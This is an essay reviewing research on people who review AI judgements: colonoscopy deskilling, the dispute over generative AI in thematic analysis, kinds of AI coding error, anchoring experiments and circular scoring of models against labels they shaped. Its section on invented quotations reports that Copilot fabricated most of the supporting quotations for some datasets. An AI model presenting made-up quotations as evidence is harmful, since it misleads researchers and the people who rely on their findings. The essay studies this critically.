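Feedback can fail to correct a wrong belief when the belief determines what people see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 people who had registered as doctors on a survey site. The participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

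The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. They nevertheless trusted the labels and struggled to learn that the drug worked equally well for everyone. Their own decisions helped to hide it, because they gave the drug more often to the patients labelled as sensitive. Suppose a doctor treats 27 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, she will see

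27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 19.5 recoveries

in the first group and

15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.2 = 13.5 recoveries

in the second. The label then looks right, although it merely influenced whom she treated. To find the error, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing at all, and the doctors failed to realise that as well.

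The researchers withheld everything a real doctor would know about a patient, so the only information besides the AI's label was the outcomes. Still, the experiment is a warning for reviewers, who may look for evidence of a theme mainly in the comments the AI has already coded with it. They will find some there, but they won't learn whether the theme also appears in the comments the AI left out.

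### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The doctors discussed so far all had AI advice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happens without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. A laboratory can confirm that a removed growth was an adenoma, but it can't identify the ones the doctor missed. Researchers therefore measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

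Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

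The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rate fell in all four centres and for most endoscopists, but rose for four. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed, but these are rare enough that a study of this size could have missed a difference.

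All four centres adopted AI within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without it, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel would have helped to settle this, but the researchers had none.

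The figures for colonoscopies with AI make the cause even harder to identify. During the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A randomised trial of the same system had found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Detection with AI was therefore also lower than expected. A busy schedule or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation that also fits the data, that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in their unaided groups have already come to rely on it.

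The rate fell most in the two centres where it had started highest. Part of this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter is followed by a more ordinary one. But that would explain the fall in all four centres only if they had all started with an unusually good quarter.

### Skill or habit

Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The amount of practice they were still getting supports his view. They performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first, whereas the airline pilots whose navigation had suffered had let a computer do it for years.

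A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was looking for polyps. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI's help are less motivated and less focused without it. An endoscopist who expects a box to appear around anything suspicious may search less thoroughly on a day when the AI is off. In The Hospitalist, the researchers described "a genuine change in behavior", which is more cautious than the word "deskilling" in their paper's title.

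If the cause is habit, the effect should fade once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. One of them had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

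| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Neither group's performance changed significantly from before the AI period to after it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times those before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in the Norwegian clinics, though a smaller one is possible.

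Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, and suggest that the effect is temporary. This explanation for the differing results is reasonable, but there are others. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had no reliance to recover from. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which a slightly less thorough doctor might miss. Among the inexperienced doctors, the phases stretched over about two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

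Another study also found no decline. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In their unaided work, those who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the rest did not change significantly. These doctors used AI throughout, as the Polish ones had, so any temporary effect of having it available should have appeared here too, although three years of experience may have masked it.

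Cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile for a reason the heart-sound experiment did not measure. Schlicker and colleagues note that a doctor who has to make an independent assessment every time keeps practising that skill, even if she changes her assessment after seeing the AI's output. This takes extra time on every case. A coding team could find out whether it needs to spend that time by having reviewers code one batch of comments without the tool during a week when they are otherwise using it, and another batch a month after they have stopped. If they do badly only on the first batch, they have picked up a habit of relying on the tool, but if they do badly on both, they have probably lost some skill.

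## What counts as an error in a thematic coding

Researchers have no independent test to settle a disagreement over how to code a comment, whereas a biopsy can often settle one over a mammogram. Some researchers deny that coding can be accurate at all, which makes it hard to say what a reviewer of AI codes should look for. But researchers on both sides treat some things as clear mistakes, such as quoting words that nobody said. Other errors are harder to recognise, mainly because a reviewer has to read much more to see them.

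### The dispute over reflexive analysis

In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter in a methods journal, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) speak for 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. The five authors include Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis. They argue that the method requires a subjective researcher whose own position shapes the reading and who keeps examining how it does so. They consider the use of a language model inconsistent with the method because they believe a model cannot be that researcher.

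In a sympathetic blog post, *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, Glessmer (2026) divides the case against generative AI into three arguments: it cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by people, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The signatories concede that the last objection is more ethical than methodological, but they regard all three as connected. They reject generative AI in every phase of the analysis, including initial coding, so a researcher could not let a model suggest codes and then interpret the data themselves.

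In another post, Glessmer quotes a 2023 paper in which Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because coding is interpretation. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) oppose AI in qualitative research more generally, because they think the benefits do not justify the risks.

Several replies share these worries but reject a ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, endorses the concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis instead of refusing all use. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that total rejection could stop methods from developing, and say that it rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers already use AI.

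In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (June 2026), Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which researchers can run on their own computers. They think a model can be useful whether or not it understands language as people do, because it represents each word according to its context across a long text. They suggest asking a model for rival readings of a passage, or having the researcher analyse part of the data alone and then compare her interpretation with the model's.

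*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they perform. De Paoli proposes asking whether a researcher and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He objects that the letter relies on philosophical assumptions where researchers should run experiments.

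*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study in which an AI analysed 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions and agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. Goh heads a company with an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a financial interest in such results. In one disagreement, the AI had accepted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, while the analysts had dismissed it. The difference made the analysts reconsider what they counted as reasoning.

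The 96% agreement with experts does not answer the letter, because people who deny that coding can be accurate have no reason to care about it. The anecdote is a better reply, since it suggests that a model can prompt analysts to examine their own thinking even if it cannot examine its own. But the analysts could reconsider their view only because they had already formed one, and a reviewer who starts from the AI's codes may never form one. Whether people are leading the analysis, in Greenhalgh's sense, therefore depends on when they see the AI's codes as well as on who has the final say.

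Someone who denies that a coding can be accurate can still call one wrong. Jowsey also led a test of Microsoft's Copilot in which invented quotations counted as errors. De Paoli blames those quotations on poor use of the software but doesn't defend them.

### What a reviewer needs to have read

Take another invented comment about the clinic that moved across town:

> "The new clinic's lovely, very bright. I've only been the once. My neighbour does my blood pressure now, she's got one of those machines."

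An AI could get this comment wrong in at least five ways.

| What the AI does | Kind of error | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the writer as saying "it's easy to get to" | Invented quotation | A search of the comment |
| Codes the comment as criticism of the building | Reversed sentiment | The comment |
| Applies the code "digital health services" | Stretched code | The comment and the code's definition |
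| Has no theme for neighbours and relatives doing the clinic's work | Missed theme | Many other comments |
| Applies only the code "patient experience" | Flat reading | The other comments, the research question and her own judgement |

A reviewer could spot the first two errors in seconds, unless the comment about the building was sarcastic. She cannot tell from the comment alone whether the code "digital health services" is correct. It is wrong if the codebook limits it to online booking and video appointments, but right if the codebook includes devices that people use at home.

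The missed theme is even harder to judge. Read alone, this is a cheerful comment from someone with a helpful neighbour. But a reviewer who has read thirty others in which a daughter changes the dressings or a pharmacist looks at the rash may think "I've only been the once" means that the writer has stopped going. The whole set of comments can justify adding the theme, but it doesn't settle whether the theme applies to this writer, who may be healthy and rarely need a doctor.

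Nothing in the comment contradicts "patient experience". The code would fit almost any comment about a clinic, so it tells the health authority nothing.

### Invented quotations

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Copilot five sets of health-related interviews and documents that other researchers had already analysed. They used a single prompt to request a complete thematic analysis in 800 words, with four to eight themes and supporting quotations. They then searched the data for every quotation, first whole and then in fragments.

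On average, 57.5% of the quotations Copilot gave for a dataset did not appear in it. All 14 quotations for one dataset were genuine, but for another, seven of the eight were invented and one was altered. A *Correction* (2025) replaced incorrect supporting tables of quotations and themes but did not revise the averages in the paper.

The team also could not find some quotations from the published human analyses, 14.8% on average. Some of these may be genuine, because one group of researchers had released only 15 of its 54 interviews. But another group had released its full dataset, and some of its quotations were still missing from it.

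De Paoli repeated the test on the dataset with the seven invented quotations, which came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who work with them. He gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated the coding from the search for themes. This produced 273 codes, each with a quotation. He checked 21 of the quotations and traced them all to the interviews. Finding no inventions in a sample that small is compatible with a true invention rate of up to about 13%. Because he changed the model and the procedure together, it is unclear which of them helped. Still, the test shows that Copilot's results in 2024 are a poor guide to what a more careful procedure would produce.

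Four of the 21 quotations had words missing from the middle. De Paoli considers such shortening normal and discusses another example in detail. A practitioner had complained that parents attending group therapy never got any childcare, and that this was a basic thing for the service to provide. GPT-4o joined the ends of the complaint into "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", which could mean that the service didn't need to provide any. Every word is genuine, so software that searches for fragments would find them all, but a person still has to read the quotations it finds in pieces.

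### Reversed and stretched codes

The Copilot test did not count reversed sentiment, and neither do the two error analyses that follow. The nearest figure comes from *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared human coding of public datasets with the output of Muse, a tool the team developed at the RAND Corporation. The best combination of models reached a kappa of 0.71 for codes with clear definitions. Codes for sentiment or intent, such as support for Catalan independence or the use of offensive language, averaged only 0.23 in an earlier round of tests.

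Some of the disagreement came from the set-up, so this poor agreement does not mean that Muse often mistook support for opposition. The people who coded the tweets about Catalonia had to mark each one as in favour, against or neutral. Muse applied one code at a time, and the researchers could not give it this rule.

Stretched codes are easier to count. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to code about 3,000 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software. In the emails, members debated whether new projects had passed their probation. The six codes covered reasons for a verdict, such as the health of a project's community or the involvement of its mentors. For each code, one researcher then checked 60 emails that had received it.

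Of these codes, 8% were wrong for corporate involvement, 12% for community vitality, 20% for policy compliance, 27% for cultural alignment, 47% for technical and market appeal, and 53% for mentor engagement. Most of the errors in the last two categories were misinterpretations of the definition. For example, GPT-4o applied the mentor engagement code to emails that merely mentioned a mentor's view, although the definition required some assessment of the mentoring.

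These rates surprised the team, because the same codes had F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00 in testing. But the test emails contained an unusually high share of relevant ones. Suppose a model applies a code to every comment that fits it, and also to 5% of the rest. If 50 of 100 comments fit, the model applies the code correctly 50 times and wrongly two or three times. If only five fit, it applies the code wrongly about five times, so roughly half of its codes are wrong. The two worst codes in the emails were also the rarest, each fitting about one email in twenty. Rarity is only part of the explanation, since corporate involvement was also uncommon and had the fewest errors. Still, a team that tests its tool on comments chosen for their rich content should expect more stretched codes in the full dataset.

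The team had not anticipated the second kind of error. Some emails discussed a criterion without using it to judge a project, for example by debating whether a rule was really Apache policy. The researchers had treated such cases as marginal until the audit showed how common they were. They could not have found this gap in their definition from a single email. After finding it, they tightened their coding rules and corrected some of the human codes they had used as the standard.

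### When the human code is the mistake

Matveyenko and colleagues studied why Muse and human coders disagreed on two datasets, Reddit posts about eating disorders and dieting and interviews about sustainability. From each dataset, they examined 50 surplus codes, which are codes that Muse had applied and the human coder had not. They also examined codes that Muse had missed, 50 from Reddit but only three from the interviews, which is too few to be informative. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

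| Cause of the disagreement | Surplus codes, Reddit | Missed codes, Reddit | Surplus codes, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder departed from the code's definition | 66% | 74% | 96% |
| Code poorly defined | 80% | 71% | 18% |
| Cut-off for applying the code set badly | 24% | 16% | 2% |
| Unexplained error by the model | 35% | 17% | 2% |

The researchers used a fifth category for passages that were too short to judge without their context. One pair of codes was poorly defined. The codebook described "thinspiration" as a drive for thinness and "weight loss" as body weight loss, so a passage in which someone says they want to be thinner could reasonably receive either code or both.

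If these figures are right, much of what looks like AI error in an agreement score is human inconsistency. Disagreements also became slightly more common over the last 200 Reddit posts, perhaps because the human coders were getting tired, though the later posts may have been harder to code.

The figures need some caution, because the two people who sorted the disagreements belonged to the team that developed Muse and could see its reasoning. On their first attempt they agreed with a kappa of 0.11, barely better than chance. They disagreed about, among other things, whether the person or the model had made the mistake. After several meetings they reached 0.91, which shows that they had settled on a common rule, but another pair might have chosen a different one. Even experienced researchers who can see the definition, the passage and the model's reasoning may disagree about whose error it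 is.

### Missed themes and missing people

Dunivin and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck the codes it had applied, with instructions about the mistakes they had found. F1 for mentor engagement rose from 0.55 to 0.79. But GPT-4o rechecked only codes it had already applied, so it could not add any it had missed.

Copilot drew most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of data, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. In the parenting study, all eight of its themes were about parents, even though 21 of the 33 participants were practitioners. A reviewer could have found all eight reasonable without noticing that the practitioners were missing. She would have had to know who was in the study, just as a civil servant can notice a theme missing from a consultation's list only if she knows what people wrote.

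When De Paoli analysed the interviews with parents and practitioners separately, neither analysis produced a theme about trauma, which the original researchers had found in both groups. A trauma theme appeared when he analysed all the interviews together. A missing theme is an error when the analysis leaves out something that many participants said and that matters to the research question. It is not always an error, because researchers can reasonably divide the same material into different themes.

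Missed codes do more harm when they affect some people more than others. According to Dunivin and colleagues' summary of *Using large language models for qualitative analysis can introduce serious bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025), a model's coding errors can vary systematically with the speaker's characteristics, which biases any conclusions researchers draw from the codes.

Suppose the health authority receives 200 comments from native English speakers and 200 from people writing in a second language, and 60 in each group describe going without care. An AI misses 30 of these 120 comments. If it misses 15 in each group, it counts 45 in each. The total is too low, but the comparison between the groups is right. If it misses six from the native speakers and 24 from the others, perhaps because it handles less fluent English badly, it counts 54 and 36. The authority would then conclude that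 going without care is more common among native speakers.

The AI's recall is 75% in both cases, so the team couldn't tell them apart from the overall score. A reviewer reading one comment at a time would see 30 mistakes with no obvious connection. To find the pattern, the team would have to code a sample from each group independently and compare the misses.

### Flat readings and polished codes

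*No life, no understanding* describes a novice researcher's attempt to use Gemini and Copilot to help interpret interviews about student experience. It argues that handing interpretation to AI risks missing what an experience feels like and why it matters to the person. One researcher's account cannot show how often this happens, and anyone counting shallow interpretations would first have to decide how deep an interpretation should go.

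Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, asked experts for that judgement directly. Four evaluators read 24 passages from interviews about software engineers' well-being. For each passage, they saw codes from experienced researchers next to codes from a language model, without knowing which were which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and answered the research question. One evaluator declined to judge one passage. The evaluators preferred the model's codes in 58 of the remaining 95 judgements (61%).

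In one passage, an interviewer asked how the company promoted diversity and inclusion, and the engineer replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first label is a flat reading, regardless of who wrote it, because it gives the topic but leaves out the engineer's answer.

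Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may have preferred the model's codes because they were polished and easy to read. The human codes were often longer, less uniform and sometimes repetitive, even where they were more interpretive. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by, for example, rewriting both sets of codes in the same style. The evaluators also praised some of the model's codes for their depth and for recognising metaphors.

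The 61% preference for the model's codes also came mostly from one evaluator, who chose them 20 times out of 23. The other three together chose them 38 times out of 72, which is close to an even split. The result is good evidence that experts do not reliably prefer human codes when they can't see who wrote them, but weak evidence that the model's codes were better, especially because the evaluators judged single passages and had not done the full analysis.

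In a second round, the evaluators scored a new batch of the model's codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The lowest average, 2.59, was for the balance between surface and deeper meaning, and in several comments they said that the codes stayed too close to the literal text. This was partly because the prompt specified semantic coding, which deals with what people say explicitly. A team that wants deeper readings would need to request them before counting their absence as the model's error.

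The model's explanations of why it had chosen each passage received the highest average score, 3.21. The evaluators found them persuasive, but warned that a strong explanation sometimes hid a weak code or relied on assumptions that were not in the data. A reviewer has to go back to the interview to find such an assumption, because it has no exact wording for software to search for, as an invented quotation does.

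## Experiments on people who correct an AI's judgement of text

People who review an AI's codes usually see them before forming their own view. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. To measure it in text coding, researchers need people to code with and without suggestions. Two teams did this with versions of GPT-4. That model is now old, so their results are a poor guide to how well AI codes text today, but the way people respond to suggestions has probably changed less than the models have.

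### Four experts and their topic lists

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to analyse hour-long interviews with people who shape India's AI policy. In the first stage, two experts drew up topics from the transcripts alone. The other two also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts in which the model had already marked those topics. Each pair then merged its two lists.

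The unaided pair ended up with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and seldom added their own.

These totals exaggerate the difference in what people noticed. Working alone, the unaided experts had found 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts 14 and 12. The unaided pair had eight topics in common and kept every topic, which gave them 27 (14 + 21 − 8). The aided pair had six in common, so keeping every topic would have given them 20, but they condensed their list further. With two people in each group, one person who read more thoroughly or condensed the list more could account for much of the gap.

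All four experts discussed both lists and agreed on a final 20 topics. The model's list covered 15 of these, some only through broader or narrower topics. It missed civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia, all of which the experts who had worked without the model considered important. If everyone had started from the model's list, the team might never have discussed these five topics.

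Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare and possibly subtle. That description fits four of them, which each covered 2% to 6% of the first set of interviews, but civil society advocacy covered 16%. The figure of 15 out of 20 may also overstate the model's performance, because the aided pair had brought many of the model's topics into the final discussion.

### Coding with and without suggestions

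In the second stage, each expert used the agreed topics to code one new interview unaided and to correct the model's codes on another. Each interview had about 44 paragraphs, and a paragraph could have several topics. Two experts worked on each interview, one unaided and one correcting the model's codes.

The experts averaged 96 words a minute unaided and 225 with suggestions. Individual results varied much more than these averages imply.

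| Expert | Agreement with the model, unaided (kappa) | Agreement when correcting its codes (kappa) | Words a minute, unaided | Words a minute, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of the average speeds because of interruptions. Including that expert would cut the average gain from 133% to about 64%. Speed and agreement did not always rise together. The third expert worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with the model hardly any more than before, while the first agreed with it much more but saved little time.

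The model's scores also depended on which human codes the researchers compared its codes with. Its precision was 44.0% and its recall 57.7% against independent coding, and 71.4% and 79.5% against the experts' corrected versions. The model's codes for the four interviews were the same in both comparisons, so the difference in scores came entirely from the human codes.

The second pair of figures measures influence as well as accuracy, because a code in the corrected version may be there only because the model suggested it. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much influence there was. Let p be the share of the model's codes that an independent coder would also assign, and let a be the share of its other codes that a reviewer keeps. If she keeps every code she would have assigned herself, then

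precision against reviewed codes = p + (1 − p) × a

With the figures above, 0.714 = 0.44 + 0.56a, so a is about 0.49. The experts apparently kept about half of the codes that a colleague working alone had not assigned. The estimate is rough because some of the difference comes from experts reading the same interview differently.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, because only the suggestions differed between the two settings. This supports the claim that the suggestions changed the coding, but not that they made it worse. An expert might keep a suggested code out of deference, or because it reminds her of a topic she had overlooked.

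Unaided coders do overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' attributes in several languages, compared routine human labels with an expert's later review. The original labels were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine categories, but recall was often only around 0.5. The review concentrated on texts where there had been disagreement, so recall was probably better on other texts. Still, some of the codes that Choi's experts kept may have been correct.

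Only one expert coded each interview without help, so the experiment also could not measure how often two unaided experts would have agreed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed. A precision of 44% might therefore reflect hard interviews as well as a weak model.

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the rise in agreement, but their test treats the 176 paragraphs in each setting as independent evidence, even though they came from four people reading four interviews. If suggestions had no effect, there would still be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four people would agree more with the model when they saw its codes. The study is good evidence that suggestions can change experts' coding, but it cannot show how large the effect is among experts in general.

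The experts' accounts do not show whether the change was an improvement. Those who received suggestions in the first stage initially questioned the labels as too general, then grew more comfortable with them and found that many matched their own thoughts. They would say this if the labels were good, but also if the labels had shaped their thinking.

### Four hundred crowdworkers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. They mainly used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had created 20 labels for the quotations, such as "family and friends" for people who influenced a decision. Five crowdworkers coded each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

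A comparison group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: as a list of suggested tags under the quotation, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answer options that were already highlighted. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama, an open model, and with conversations from Boston.

The workers took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 with lists. Those who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which must explain part of the increase. The result is evidence against a large time saving, but it does not prove that suggestions slow people down.

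Time savings seem to depend on the task. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a test in which two people labelling emotions took about 50% longer when they could not see the model's labels. Their agreement with the model was only slightly lower in that condition, so the test is also a counterexample to strong anchoring. But it began with only 40 text fragments, and the annotators had no definitions of the labels.

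The New York workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers. They also felt they understood the task and the community better, and could better explain what the community needed. About 12% of answers to the basic comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Schroeder and colleagues had deliberately made the checks easy by choosing labels on which nearly all earlier annotators agreed.

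The experiment did not test whether the workers could explain the community's needs. Such a test would have been the closest equivalent to the comprehension questions in Endsley and Kiris's navigation study. Higher confidence could come from better understanding, or from having read a plausible answer before attempting one.

The suggestions changed the labels substantially. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also applied, by how many of the five had to agree.

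| Workers who had to apply the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

By the same formula, majorities kept between 68% and 78% of the labels that an unaided majority would not have applied, compared with about half among the policy experts. Voting magnifies a shared tendency, so this difference does not mean that the experts were much more resistant. If each of five workers has a 60% chance of keeping such a label, at least three of them will keep it 68% of the time. Adding more reviewers would not cancel out the influence of a suggestion they all see.

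All five workers agreed with GPT-4 most often when its labels were already highlighted, the format closest to Consult's ticked boxes. The note saying that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found them.

The change was large enough to alter a finding. Without help, a majority of people applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only four quotations, making it by far the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second. A health department planning a campaign might reasonably give statistics a much bigger part based on the second count. The experiment does not establish that the first count was right, but the department would need to know that the count depended on whether people had seen the model's labels first.

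### Scoring a model on labels it has shaped

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against each set of human labels, treating those labels as correct. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. The corresponding scores for Llama were 0.44 and 0.79.

Suppose an independent coder and an AI each assign "going without care" to ten comments about the clinic, but only five of the comments are the same. Measured against the independent coder, the AI's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A reviewer then starts from the AI's codes. She keeps the code on the five comments that the independent coder also chose and on three of the other five, and she notices only two of the five comments that the AI missed. Her version also has ten coded comments, eight of which the AI had coded, so the AI's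 precision, recall and F1 against her version are all 0.8.

The AI's work is the same in both cases. The score is circular because the AI helped write the answer key. The total doesn't reveal the problem either, since both versions contain ten comments.

The increase varied widely across labels. GPT-4's F1 for "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its F1 for discussions of life after the pandemic was 0.81 both times. When people already agree with the model unaided, its suggestions can change little. The scores may therefore be most inflated for the labels that most need an independent check.

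Reviewers who correct the same AI codes will also tend to agree with one another because they all started from those codes, so a high kappa between them does not prove that they judged the text independently. A second model is not a safe substitute for an unaided person either. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (F1 of 0.62) much more closely than either matched the unaided workers.

Official evaluations that treat corrected codes as the right answer are circular in the same way. To avoid this, someone has to code at least a sample without seeing the AI's version. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI understands relationships between people in videos, includes such a check. People reviewed the scores GPT-5 proposed and changed 25.3% of them. On 35 of the 191 videos, the revised scores agreed with fully human ones at a kappa of 0.84.

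They caution that this cannot distinguish accurate scores from anchored ones. It is somewhat reassuring, because revised scores badly distorted by anchoring should have matched the fully human scores less well. But a sample of 35 videos could miss a distortion that affected only a few kinds of relationship.

Some teams now build precautions into the coding process. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own. One form of cognitive forcing uses the same order, which also provides independent labels for scoring the model. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person and a model label each claim separately, and a judge settles their disagreements without knowing which label came from which. The judge can still favor one label, but not because of its source. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows people two conflicting model outputs, so they have no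 single suggestion to accept.

### When the suggestion is known to be wrong

Neither anchoring experiment had an independent standard for deciding whether a suggestion had improved a label, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist stating which of the student's five answers were correct. The checklist showed four correct answers for some teachers, making the fair mark 8 and the suggested mark too harsh, and only one for others, making the fair mark 2 and the suggested mark too lenient. The researchers also told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

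Each teacher then gave their own mark. The table shows the average difference between that mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Distance, mark from "colleague" | Distance, mark from "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark more when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. The unadjusted difference in the table is about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the results support, although the text under it correctly describes the finding about harsh marks.

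The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two cases, so the label probably works differently for each.

The label explained only part of the remaining error. Even when the mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers left an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points of a three-point error uncorrected, although they had a checklist from which they could work out the fair mark. The suggested mark of 5 probably influenced them strongly regardless of its source. But the experiment cannot measure that influence, because no group marked the work without a suggestion and some teachers may not have wanted to mark strictly by the checklist.

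Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers rated the marker's competence after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. The paper also reports that teachers considered human markers more able than AI in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh.

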